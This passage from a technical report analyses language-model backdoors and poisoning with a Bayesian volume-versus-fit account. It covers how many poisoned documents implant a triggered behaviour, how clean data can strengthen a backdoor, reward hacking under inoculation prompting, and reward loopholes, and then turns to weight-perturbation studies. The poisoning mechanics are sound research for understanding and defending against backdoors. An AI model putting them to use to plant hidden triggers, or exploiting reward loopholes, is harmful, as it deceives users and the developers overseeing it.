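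That poison came to about 100 million tokens, compared with about 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced it to about 500,000 tokens, the largest model's success rate stayed above zero. Because models of all three sizes were trained on the same text, the experiment also suggests that larger models learn this kind of backdoor from fewer examples.

### The posterior odds of a backdoor

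The earlier formula for weighing volume against fit offers a simple explanation of the constant number. Suppose that the backdoored solution has e^(−K) times the prior volume of the clean one. Each poisoned document lowers its loss relative to the clean solution by g nats, and each clean document raises it by d nats. After m poisoned and n clean documents,

log-odds of the backdoor = mg − nd − K

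*ICLShield* (2025) similarly separates the prior, the poisoned examples and the clean examples, but for a model that learns from examples in its prompt instead of by training.

Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so if the two solutions behave identically without it, d is zero and clean documents favor neither. The backdoor then becomes the more probable solution once m exceeds K/g, whatever the size of the clean corpus. With the invented figures K = 20,000 and g = 80, the threshold is 20,000/80 = 250 poisoned documents, which cancel an initial disadvantage of a factor of about 10^8,700.

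The condition that d is zero matters a great deal because clean corpora are large. Suppose the backdoor slightly worsens predictions on ordinary text, adding 0.0000001 nats of loss per clean token. The table shows how many poisoned documents would then be needed with the same K and g.

| Model size, weights | Clean tokens | Cost on clean text, nats | Poisoned documents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 1,200 | 265 |
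| 2 billion | 40 billion | 4,000 | 300 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 14,000 | 425 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 26,000 | 575 |

Souly and colleagues found no such increase. If the Bayesian account is right, their backdoor must have left the models' predictions on ordinary text almost unchanged, or larger models must have offset the harm to those predictions in some other way.

For damage to a model's ordinary writing, by contrast, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that perplexity on clean text rises roughly as a power of the corrupted share of the training text. The odds formula gives a reason for the difference. Without a trigger, corrupted and clean text provide conflicting evidence about the same inputs, so every clean document is evidence against the corruption.

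The formula explains the figure of 250 less well. A trigger of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 47 bits, or 32 nats, to specify. Even if the behaviour took another 200 bits, K would be about 171 nats, and three documents at 80 nats each would outweigh it. So either the volume of a backdoor is far smaller than its short description suggests, which the simplicity bound permits, or training needs many more examples than exact posterior sampling would. Nobody has measured K for a real backdoor. Exact sampling would also go from almost never producing the backdoor to almost always producing it within one or two documents of the threshold, whereas the measured effect grew over dozens.

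### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

Adding clean data can help a model learn a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for prompts that contained the name Michael. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words. The copy never answered questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for prompts with other names or no name, the copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as on the combined set had no effect.

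The same thing happened in a small network that classified handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The network then misread 9.8 per cent of patched images of other digits as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent.

These results make sense if the network can learn a third solution besides the backdoor and the clean one. In the poisoned lists, the name always appears together with the number task, so a network can associate the German with either. If it associates the German with the task, it behaves normally in conversation. Clean lists contain the task without the German, so they favour the association with the name.

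Clarke and colleagues express the idea in a regression model with one coefficient for the task and one for the trigger. The share of the trait that appears in ordinary conversation with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/m + c/(a + qn))

Here m and n are again the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how strongly a penalty limits changes to the task coefficient and the trigger coefficient, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 without clean data and about 0.76 with 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples (q = 1). Unrelated clean data (q = 0) leave L at 0.03. The penalty on squared coefficients is equivalent to a Gaussian prior, so this account is still Bayesian, but it has one more hypothesis than the simple odds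 formula. The account does not explain why 50,000 or more poisoned lists taught another model the trait without any clean data.

In Souly and colleagues' Llama experiment, the training data always contained equal numbers of poisoned requests and harmful requests that the model had to refuse. The data therefore included harmful requests both with and without the trigger from the start, and the clean data that they varied were ordinary harmless instructions. That may be why adding clean data made so little difference.

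The effect also appears with inoculation prompting, a common safety technique that adds an instruction asking for an unwanted behaviour during training, so that the model does not show the behaviour when the instruction is absent. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking under such an instruction. With that instruction present, the share of misaligned answers to general questions rose from 4.3 per cent before training to 6.7 per cent after it. When clean examples under a normal instruction made up 80 per cent of the training data, the share rose to 15.7 per cent, while misalignment under the normal instruction stayed near its original level. Testing the poisoned examples alone would therefore have missed most of the increase.

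### What the odds leave out

A posterior does not depend on the order of the data, but the result of training does. In the Llama experiments, poisoned examples worked best when Souly and colleagues spread them evenly. When all of them came at the beginning, later clean training mostly erased the backdoor, and the attack's success rate was close to zero after 100,000 clean examples. In the odds formula, earlier evidence keeps its full weight. When the learning rate fell steadily during the run, poisoned examples at the end had little effect because the steps had become too small.

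Step size mattered even when the order was random. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, reducing the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. In experiments on a partly trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, packing more poisoned examples into each batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that a network needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, as well as a certain amount of evidence. The optimiser can also determine whether a backdoor forms. In one of Clarke and colleagues' German experiments, the backdoor never appeared when they replaced a variant of Adam with plain SGD.

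The formula also doesn't explain why K/g should stay the same as models grow. A larger network has a different prior and may learn more from each document. So the runs that varied the amount of clean text at a fixed model size are better evidence for the Bayesian reading than the comparison between models with 600 million and 13 billion weights.

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) offer an explanation that does not use a posterior. They solve a model with a single unit that can respond to the square of one feature of the input. If the feature is fixed in advance, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate grows as 1/√π, where π is the poisoned share of the data. If the unit can adapt its feature to the trigger, the required strength grows only as 1/π^(1/4). If the clean data grow twentyfold while the number of poisoned examples stays the same,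 the trigger would have to be about 4.5 times as strong with a fixed feature, but only about 2.1 times with a learned one.

This weakens the dependence on the poisoned share but does not remove it. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, kept the same trigger throughout. The result does suggest that volume estimates based on infinitely wide networks, which cannot learn features, may overstate how hard backdoors are for ordinary networks to learn.

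### From planted backdoors to loopholes

Backdoors show that a model can learn a behaviour with small prior volume when the training data demonstrate it directly. Adding clean data is not a reliable defence, since the backdoor may keep its advantage on the poisoned documents. Examples that contradict the behaviour can work much better. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned two of their backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo models on German questions with English answers, and about 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent.

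Unlike a planted backdoor, a loophole in a reward can be learned without any example of it in the training data. Every poisoned document pushes the weights towards the backdoor, even if the model would never have produced the behaviour itself. In reinforcement learning, the model has to exploit the loophole before the reward can reinforce it. If it does so once in 10,000 attempts, it will produce 250 examples in about 2.5 million attempts, and probably fewer, because each rewarded example makes the next more likely. If volume in weight space is related to what a partly trained model tries, small volume could still protect against an undemonstrated loophole by making the model less likely to exploit it the first time.

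Some loopholes fall between these cases. When graders consistently prefer longer answers, their marks expose the model to the loophole, just as poisoned documents expose it to a backdoor, although nobody planted the loophole. The model then doesn't have to discover the loophole by chance, and a few hundred such marks might be enough for the model to learn it.

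## Volume around trained language models

The backdoor experiments show that language models can learn behaviours with tiny prior volumes, but nobody measured those volumes. Most volume measurements come from image networks with at most a few million weights. Language models differ from these networks in ways that change the volume hypothesis's predictions and how researchers can test them.

### What changes from small image networks

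Most of the image networks were trained until they labelled every training image correctly. A language model learns to predict the next token, and text is only partly predictable. After "She opened the", several words are reasonable, so even the best possible model has a positive loss. No network predicts every token with certainty, so the all-or-nothing posterior is useless here, but the graded posterior, which weighs volume against fit, still works.

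A language model is also trained on much of its pretraining text only once. Each new batch therefore tests the model on unseen text from the same source, so a network that fits the training data is unlikely to fail on such text. It remains unclear how the model behaves on inputs that the text rarely or never contains. Many loopholes and backdoors show up only on those inputs.

Language models also differ in width. Mingard and colleagues' Gaussian-process estimate suited a network whose hidden layers were wider than its input. A language model's layers are much narrower than its input. If each token is represented by 50,000 zeros and ones, one for each token in the vocabulary, a model that reads 1,000 tokens has 50 million input values, but its layers typically have a few thousand units. Estimates for infinitely wide networks are a poor guide to such a model.

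Finally, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning start from pretrained weights θ₀ instead of random ones. A natural prior for this stage is a Gaussian centred on them:

p(θ) ∝ e^(−|θ − θ₀|²/(2σ²))

Bayes' rule still applies, but the volumes can be very different. A behaviour that random weights would practically never produce may be common among small changes to a model that almost has it already. A strict Bayesian would use the whole pretraining posterior as the new prior. That posterior is narrow in directions that affect ordinary text and wide in others. A Gaussian with the same width in every direction is a cruder substitute but is easy to sample.

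### A probability with 360 million zeros

Scherlis and Belrose applied their radius-based estimator to Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights. They estimated the chance that a draw from the initialization distribution lands near the trained network and behaves almost exactly as it does. Their measure of behaviour was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the trained network gives each possible next token x a probability p(x), and another network gives it q(x), the divergence is

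KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

where the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero if the two networks agree exactly, and large if q is tiny for a token that is likely under p. When p splits its probability evenly between two tokens and q splits it 57 to 43, the divergence is about 0.01 nats. The order matters. With p at 50 to 50 and q at 99 to 1, KL(p‖q) is about 1.61 nats, while KL(q‖p) is about 0.64.

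Scherlis and Belrose averaged the divergence over 10,926 tokens of text and set the cutoff at 0.01 nats. They estimated the probability of drawing a network within that cutoff at about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or about 12 decimal digits per weight.

Language models commonly run on 16-bit weights, which hold only three or four significant digits, with little change in their output, so each weight does not have to be right to 12 digits. Some of the remaining digits may reflect how far training has moved the weights. The density of a Gaussian five standard deviations from its centre is about 1/270,000 of the density at the centre, which adds more than five digits for a weight at that distance, however loosely the network constrains it.

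The estimate is also probably too low, for the reason illustrated earlier with the uneven ellipsoid. If the logarithm of a single estimate followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 nats, a typical estimate would fall 500,000 nats short of the true value. Stretching the directions with Adam's stored averages raised the Pythia estimates only modestly. The method also leaves out copies of the network with reordered units, but even 10^55,109 orderings, the number for the similarly sized ResNet-50, would barely change a probability this small.

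The estimate still gives an upper limit on how much volume could matter in pretraining. A probability of 1 in 10^360,000,000 is about 830 million nats. The Pythia models were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, so this comes to less than 0.003 nats per token. If pretraining sampled from the posterior, a solution that filled nearly all of weight space but had an average loss 0.003 nats per token higher would still be less probable than the trained network. Volume could determine which of two solutions is more probable only if their losses are closer than that. Two models that differ only in rare situations could easily be that close.

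The cutoff also allows large differences in rare situations, because it applies to an average. A network that matched Pythia on 999 tokens out of every 1,000 and differed by 10 nats on the remaining one would be at the limit. One neighbourhood could therefore contain networks with and without a backdoor.

Scherlis and Belrose found that the estimated volume grew roughly as the cutoff to the power n/2, where n is the number of weights. A cutoff ten times as large would multiply Pythia's volume by about 10^15,500,000, which reduces the exponent of 360 million by only about 4 per cent. An exponent of n/2 would be expected if every weight mattered, but studies of the learning coefficient usually find smaller values. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference comes from their use of KL divergence or of a Gaussian prior. Their method may also contribute, because a random direction in a large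 network is always a mixture of steep and flat ones. The loss along it therefore rises as the square of the distance, and the radius grows as the square root of the cutoff. Raising that radius to the power n gives n/2 even if many directions are almost flat.

During training, Pythia's local volume dropped rapidly at first, then declined smoothly and approximately exponentially. The estimates with and without Adam's averages followed parallel curves. The image networks' local volume declined similarly, as one would expect if a network that has learned more takes more bits to specify.

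### Random directions and the worst direction

Larger models have clearer regions of stable behaviour around their weights. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) took models with 7 to 8 billion weights, moved the weights in random directions, and tested the models' general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests. The scores stayed the same up to a certain distance and collapsed beyond it. Chen and colleagues call this stable region a basin, but this report calls it a low-loss region. In a model with half a billion weights, the scores declined gradually, and the stable region appeared and widened as models grew.

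They tested a refusal benchmark on Qwen2.5-7B more formally. When the noise added to each weight had a standard deviation of 0.01, they could say with 99 per cent confidence that more than 90 per cent of random directions left the score unchanged. Testing 44 random directions without a failure would be enough to support that claim. The result does not show what happens to the score in the remaining directions.

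Chen and colleagues also searched for the most damaging direction, using gradient steps to raise the loss while keeping the distance moved fixed. Even the shortest move they tried in this direction destroyed every ability they tested.

The two results are compatible because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any particular direction. With 7 billion weights, a random move of length 1 typically shifts the model by only about 1/84,000 along a given direction. If the loss is quadratic and curved in that direction alone, a move straight along it raises the loss about 7 billion times as much as a random move of the same length. A region of stable behaviour can therefore be large even if a very small move from its centre in a particular direction sharply raises the loss.

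Fine-tuning fell between these extremes. Chen and colleagues measured scores along the line between Qwen2.5-7B and an official version that its developers had trained further on similar data. The scores followed much the same pattern as in random directions. Training on Alpaca, a set of instructions unlike the model's earlier data, followed a narrower and sharper path. Ten steps of training on harmful examples destroyed the model's refusals, although its scores in mathematics and coding held up.

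The flat floor appears mainly with right-or-wrong scores. When Chen and colleagues instead scored models by the probability the models assigned to text, the landscape was smooth. A right-or-wrong score can hide gradual changes until they alter an answer, which probably explains part of the flatness. Chen and colleagues think this isn't the full explanation, because perturbed models often reached the same correct answer in differently worded sentences. Either way, networks inside one of these regions give the same benchmark answers but can differ in other behaviour.

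### Learning coefficients and plain curvature

The learning coefficient, the exponent that describes how volume shrinks as the cutoff falls, might show this landscape in more detail. It is difficult to measure in a large model because the usual Langevin sampler must stay near the trained weights. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found that under standard settings in Pythia-1B, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they restrained it strongly enough to preserve the predictions, its samples reflected only the restraint.

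Ji and colleagues therefore measured the landscape inside a region with explicit limits, including a KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats. They studied all 154 saved checkpoints of Pythia-1B on a task that requires closing nested brackets with the right type of bracket. They changed one of the model's 144 components at a time, either an attention head or one of the larger blocks between attention layers.

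Their main control was the Fisher information, the matrix of curvatures of the KL divergence around the trained weights. For a quadratic loss, the estimated coefficient is

½ Σ tμᵢ / (1 + tμᵢ)

where the μᵢ are the curvatures and t sets how strict the sampling is. The formula counts constrained directions, at about a half each. With t = 10,000, a direction with curvature 0.01 adds 0.495, while one with curvature 0.000001 adds only 0.005.

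Inside the region, the learning coefficient added almost nothing to this count, since the curvatures already determine nearly all of what it measures there. At t = 10,000, the next correction to the quadratic formula was typically 0.032 per cent of the estimate, and it was below 0.33 per cent in 90 per cent of cases.

The count also never settled on a single value. The curvatures range from large to tiny without a gap, so a stricter setting always included more directions, and between t = 10,000 and t = 1,000,000 the count grew roughly as t to the power 0.6. The earlier formula, nL + λ ln n, assumes a fixed λ, and its number of examples, n, corresponds to t. If n rises a hundredfold from 10,000, the volume term grows by half with a fixed λ, but it would grow by a factor of more than 15 with the increase that Ji and colleagues measured. The fit term rises a hundredfold, so fit still outweighs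 volume eventually, but this could take many more examples than the formula with a fixed λ predicts. The measurements are for separate components, so this is only a rough indication for a whole model.

Much of what only the unrestrained sampler picked up was a trend shared by all the components, which reflected how the loss rises far from the trained weights. However, its estimates also tracked when the model learned to represent the distance to the last open bracket, which none of the measurements inside the region did. The estimates may be useful for tracking learning, even though they do not measure the volume of weights that preserve behaviour.

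The curvature measurements were more clearly linked to function. When the total curvature of a component changed between checkpoints, the effect of removing that component tended to change too, with a median correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation again reflected a trend across the whole model. A related estimate ranked the components of the final model, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the ranking by the effect of removing them. The correlation fell to 0.16 when the brackets came from natural text. The study covers only one model and one artificial task, which the model performs correctly about 60 per cent of the time.

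### Guess and check near pretrained weights

Guess and check from scratch is hopeless for a language model, as the Pythia estimate shows. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tried it from pretrained weights instead. They added Gaussian noise to every weight of Qwen2.5 models and defined the density of solutions as

δ(m) = P[ s(θ₀ + ε) ≥ s(θ₀) + m ]

where s is the score on a task, ε is the noise and m is a required improvement. With m = 0, this is the share of the Gaussian prior's volume that does at least as well as the original model.

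The noise had a standard deviation of 0.005, and each model was tested with 500 random changes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, none of the changed versions of the smallest model, which has half a billion weights, did as well as the original. For the largest model, which has 32 billion, 64 per cent of the changed versions did. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the share was 8 per cent for the smallest model and 60 per cent for the largest.

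These shares are weak evidence of improvement, because a change that affects answers at random, helping as often as it hurts, would match or beat the original at least half the time. The share could therefore have risen from 0 to 64 per cent largely because noise does less damage to bigger models, as the wider regions reported by Chen and colleagues would suggest. The density also rose with model size when Gan and Isola required a gain of 5 percentage points, which is better evidence of real improvement.

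The improved networks tended to be specialists. A change that helped with mathematics might hurt performance in chemistry, and the rankings on seven tasks became less alike as models grew. Gan and Isola used this variety in a method called RandOpt:

1. Draw up to 5,000 random changes to the weights.
2. Score each changed network on 200 training examples.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. Let these 50 networks answer each new question, and take the most common answer.

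The method computes no gradients. For Qwen2.5-3B, it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 79.8 to 87.1 per cent and on Countdown from 10.0 to 58.4 per cent. GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, reached 83.2 and 32.6 per cent with the same training computation, though its models answered only once per question. The best single random change also improved on the original model, but by much less than the vote did.

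RandOpt needed a pretrained model. Starting from untrained weights, it scored close to zero at every model size. With pretrained weights, it did not improve a small GPT-2 model, helped a little in models with half a billion weights, and began to give large gains at about 1.5 billion.

A small experiment suggests why. Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue curves, such as straight lines and waves, then changed its weights at random. When the network had trained on many kinds of curve, different changes produced different plausible continuations. A network trained only on straight lines continued them almost perfectly, and random changes could not improve it. In an untrained network, small changes barely affected the output. Specialists near the trained weights therefore seem to depend on varied training data, although Gan and Isola leave open whether this also explains the result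 in language models.

Some of the gains came from correcting the format of answers, which had little to do with reasoning. For Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, these corrections accounted for 19.0 percentage points, while solving problems that the original model had got wrong accounted for 12.3 points.

### The same gains without changing the weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the improvements and then looked for the smallest change that would produce them. Changing all the weights raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy on Countdown from 66.6 to 90.8 per cent. They got at least 85 per cent of that gain by changing only one component in the model's first layer.

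Dufour and colleagues then ran a version that left the weights unchanged. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score. They drew one random number per token and added that same number to the token's score at every step and for every question. Adding 0.5 multiplies a token's odds against the others by about 1.65, so each set of random numbers makes some tokens slightly more likely. They scored 1,000 such sets on a small group of examples, kept the best 50 and took a vote among the resulting answers, as RandOpt does.

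On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this raised accuracy from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent. Random changes to the weights reached 74.7 per cent with the same number of draws and 80.7 per cent with five times as many. The table gives the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct in per cent. "Vote only" means the unchanged model answered each question 50 times with ordinary random sampling, without any selection.

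| Task | Original model | Changed weights, 5,000 draws | Vote only | Changed output scores, 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 90.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 91.9 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 77.7 | 81.3 |
| Olympiad problems | 38.0 | 48.3 | 49.8 | 52.5 |
| Programming | 64.3 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 73.2 |
| Ordering a story | 65.2 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 65.8 |
| Classifying reactions | 28.6 | 42.6 | 36.3 | 42.7 |

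Voting accounts for most of the gain in this model. If 51 people each have a 65 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 99 per cent of the time. A model's repeated answers share many errors, so voting helps it less. Selection mattered more for weaker models, whose typical answers were too unreliable for voting to help much. Changing the weights and changing the output scores, with 5,000 draws each, gave statistically indistinguishable results in 22 of 28 model-task pairs.

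The reply shows that RandOpt's success is not good evidence for experts in weight space. It explains the densities less well. Dufour and colleagues argue that small changes to the weights act mainly by shifting the output scores in proportion to the change. This approximation reproduced 89.7 per cent of the changes in the model's preferred token at a noise level of 0.001, but only 47.2 per cent at 0.004 and 25.3 per cent at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured their densities at 0.005, where the approximation would miss most of the changes, at least if their Qwen models respond to noise as OLMo does. Dufour and colleagues also say that useful structure may exist around pretrained weights. Their language models had no more than 8 billion weights.

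Their image results are more direct evidence against nearby experts. They randomly changed the weights of a large pretrained image network and fitted a new classifier to each version. This improved accuracy in the worst-performing group by at most 1 percentage point on two tasks where the test images differed from the training images. Changing only the scores for each class improved that accuracy by 5 to 6 points, mostly by correcting a tendency to choose some classes too often.

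### Which behaviours random search finds

If random search finds a behaviour by landing in the region that produces it, wider regions should be easier to find. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested this on 18 language models. They first showed that adding one fixed vector, the same for every input, to a model's internal state after each layer can adapt the model to a task. This gave an average accuracy of 74.6 per cent on 17 tasks, compared with 62.0 per cent for the original models and 74.5 per cent for LoRA adapters.

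They used these vectors to measure regions for nine behaviours, including answering in a given language, repeating the last word of the input and applying an arbitrary letter cipher. For each behaviour, they lengthened, shortened and rotated the trained vector until the behaviour faded. A typical vector kept at least half of its effect at 0.61 to 1.86 times its trained length, and when rotated by up to about 50 degrees.

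Gröger and colleagues then drew 300 random changes to the weights of each model, kept the best 20 for each behaviour and tested them on new examples. They counted a changed network as an expert if it still beat the original on those examples. They found experts for at least one of the nine behaviours in 8 of the 18 models. Of all the pairs of model and behaviour, none in the quarter with the narrowest regions had an expert, compared with 17 per cent in the quarter with the widest. The three behaviours with the narrowest regions had no expert in any model.

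This supports the link between a region's size and the chance of hitting it at random, though the link is loose, with a correlation of 0.43 in the eight models where the search found something. Gröger and colleagues also measured width by shifting internal states, whereas the search changed weights, and a region can be wide in one of these spaces but not the other. A failed search also doesn't prove that a behaviour is extremely rare. If 1 in 200 random changes produced it, 300 draws would miss it about 22 per cent of the time. Nor could this experiment distinguish a behaviour that appeared once in a million draws from one that never appeared.

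Pretraining also changes how easily behaviours can be elicited. In OLMo-2-7B, Gröger and colleagues trained vectors to make the model write in each of 42 non-Latin scripts. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, only 7 or 8 of the vectors worked, although LoRA adapters could already produce at least 40 of the scripts. After 105 billion tokens, 38 to 41 vectors worked. A prior centred on pretrained weights therefore depends on how long the model has trained, so a loophole's volume at one checkpoint may not predict its volume at a later one.

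### How often training lands in each region

None of these studies measured how often training ends in each region. Scherlis and Belrose measured the neighbourhood of an already trained network, Gan and Isola counted random changes, and Chen and colleagues followed chosen directions.

In Chen and colleagues' refusal experiment, most random parameter changes left refusals intact, but ten steps of training on harmful examples removed them. Volume alone therefore does not determine whether a behavior survives further training. The result is consistent with the volume hypothesis, because the harmful examples are evidence against networks that refuse, and a Bayesian posterior would also assign those networks less probability.

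Fine-tuning is the most practical setting for comparing volumes with training outcomes. Researchers could fine-tune many copies of a pretrained model with different random seeds and count how many learn a loophole and how many learn the intended rule. They could then draw random changes around the same pretrained weights, keep those that fit the fine-tuning data as well as the fine-tuned copies do, and count how many of those follow each rule. The study of BERT copies that relied on shared words includes only the first count. The second count is feasible only if random changes fit the data often enough. If one in a million did, finding 100 that fit would take about 100 million draws, 20,000 times as many as RandOpt uses.

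For training from scratch, Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the prior probability of the basin of attraction for a given final behaviour. This is nearly the same as the probability that training produces that behaviour. They propose using the training Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes to the starting weights alter the final weights, but leave the measurement to future work.
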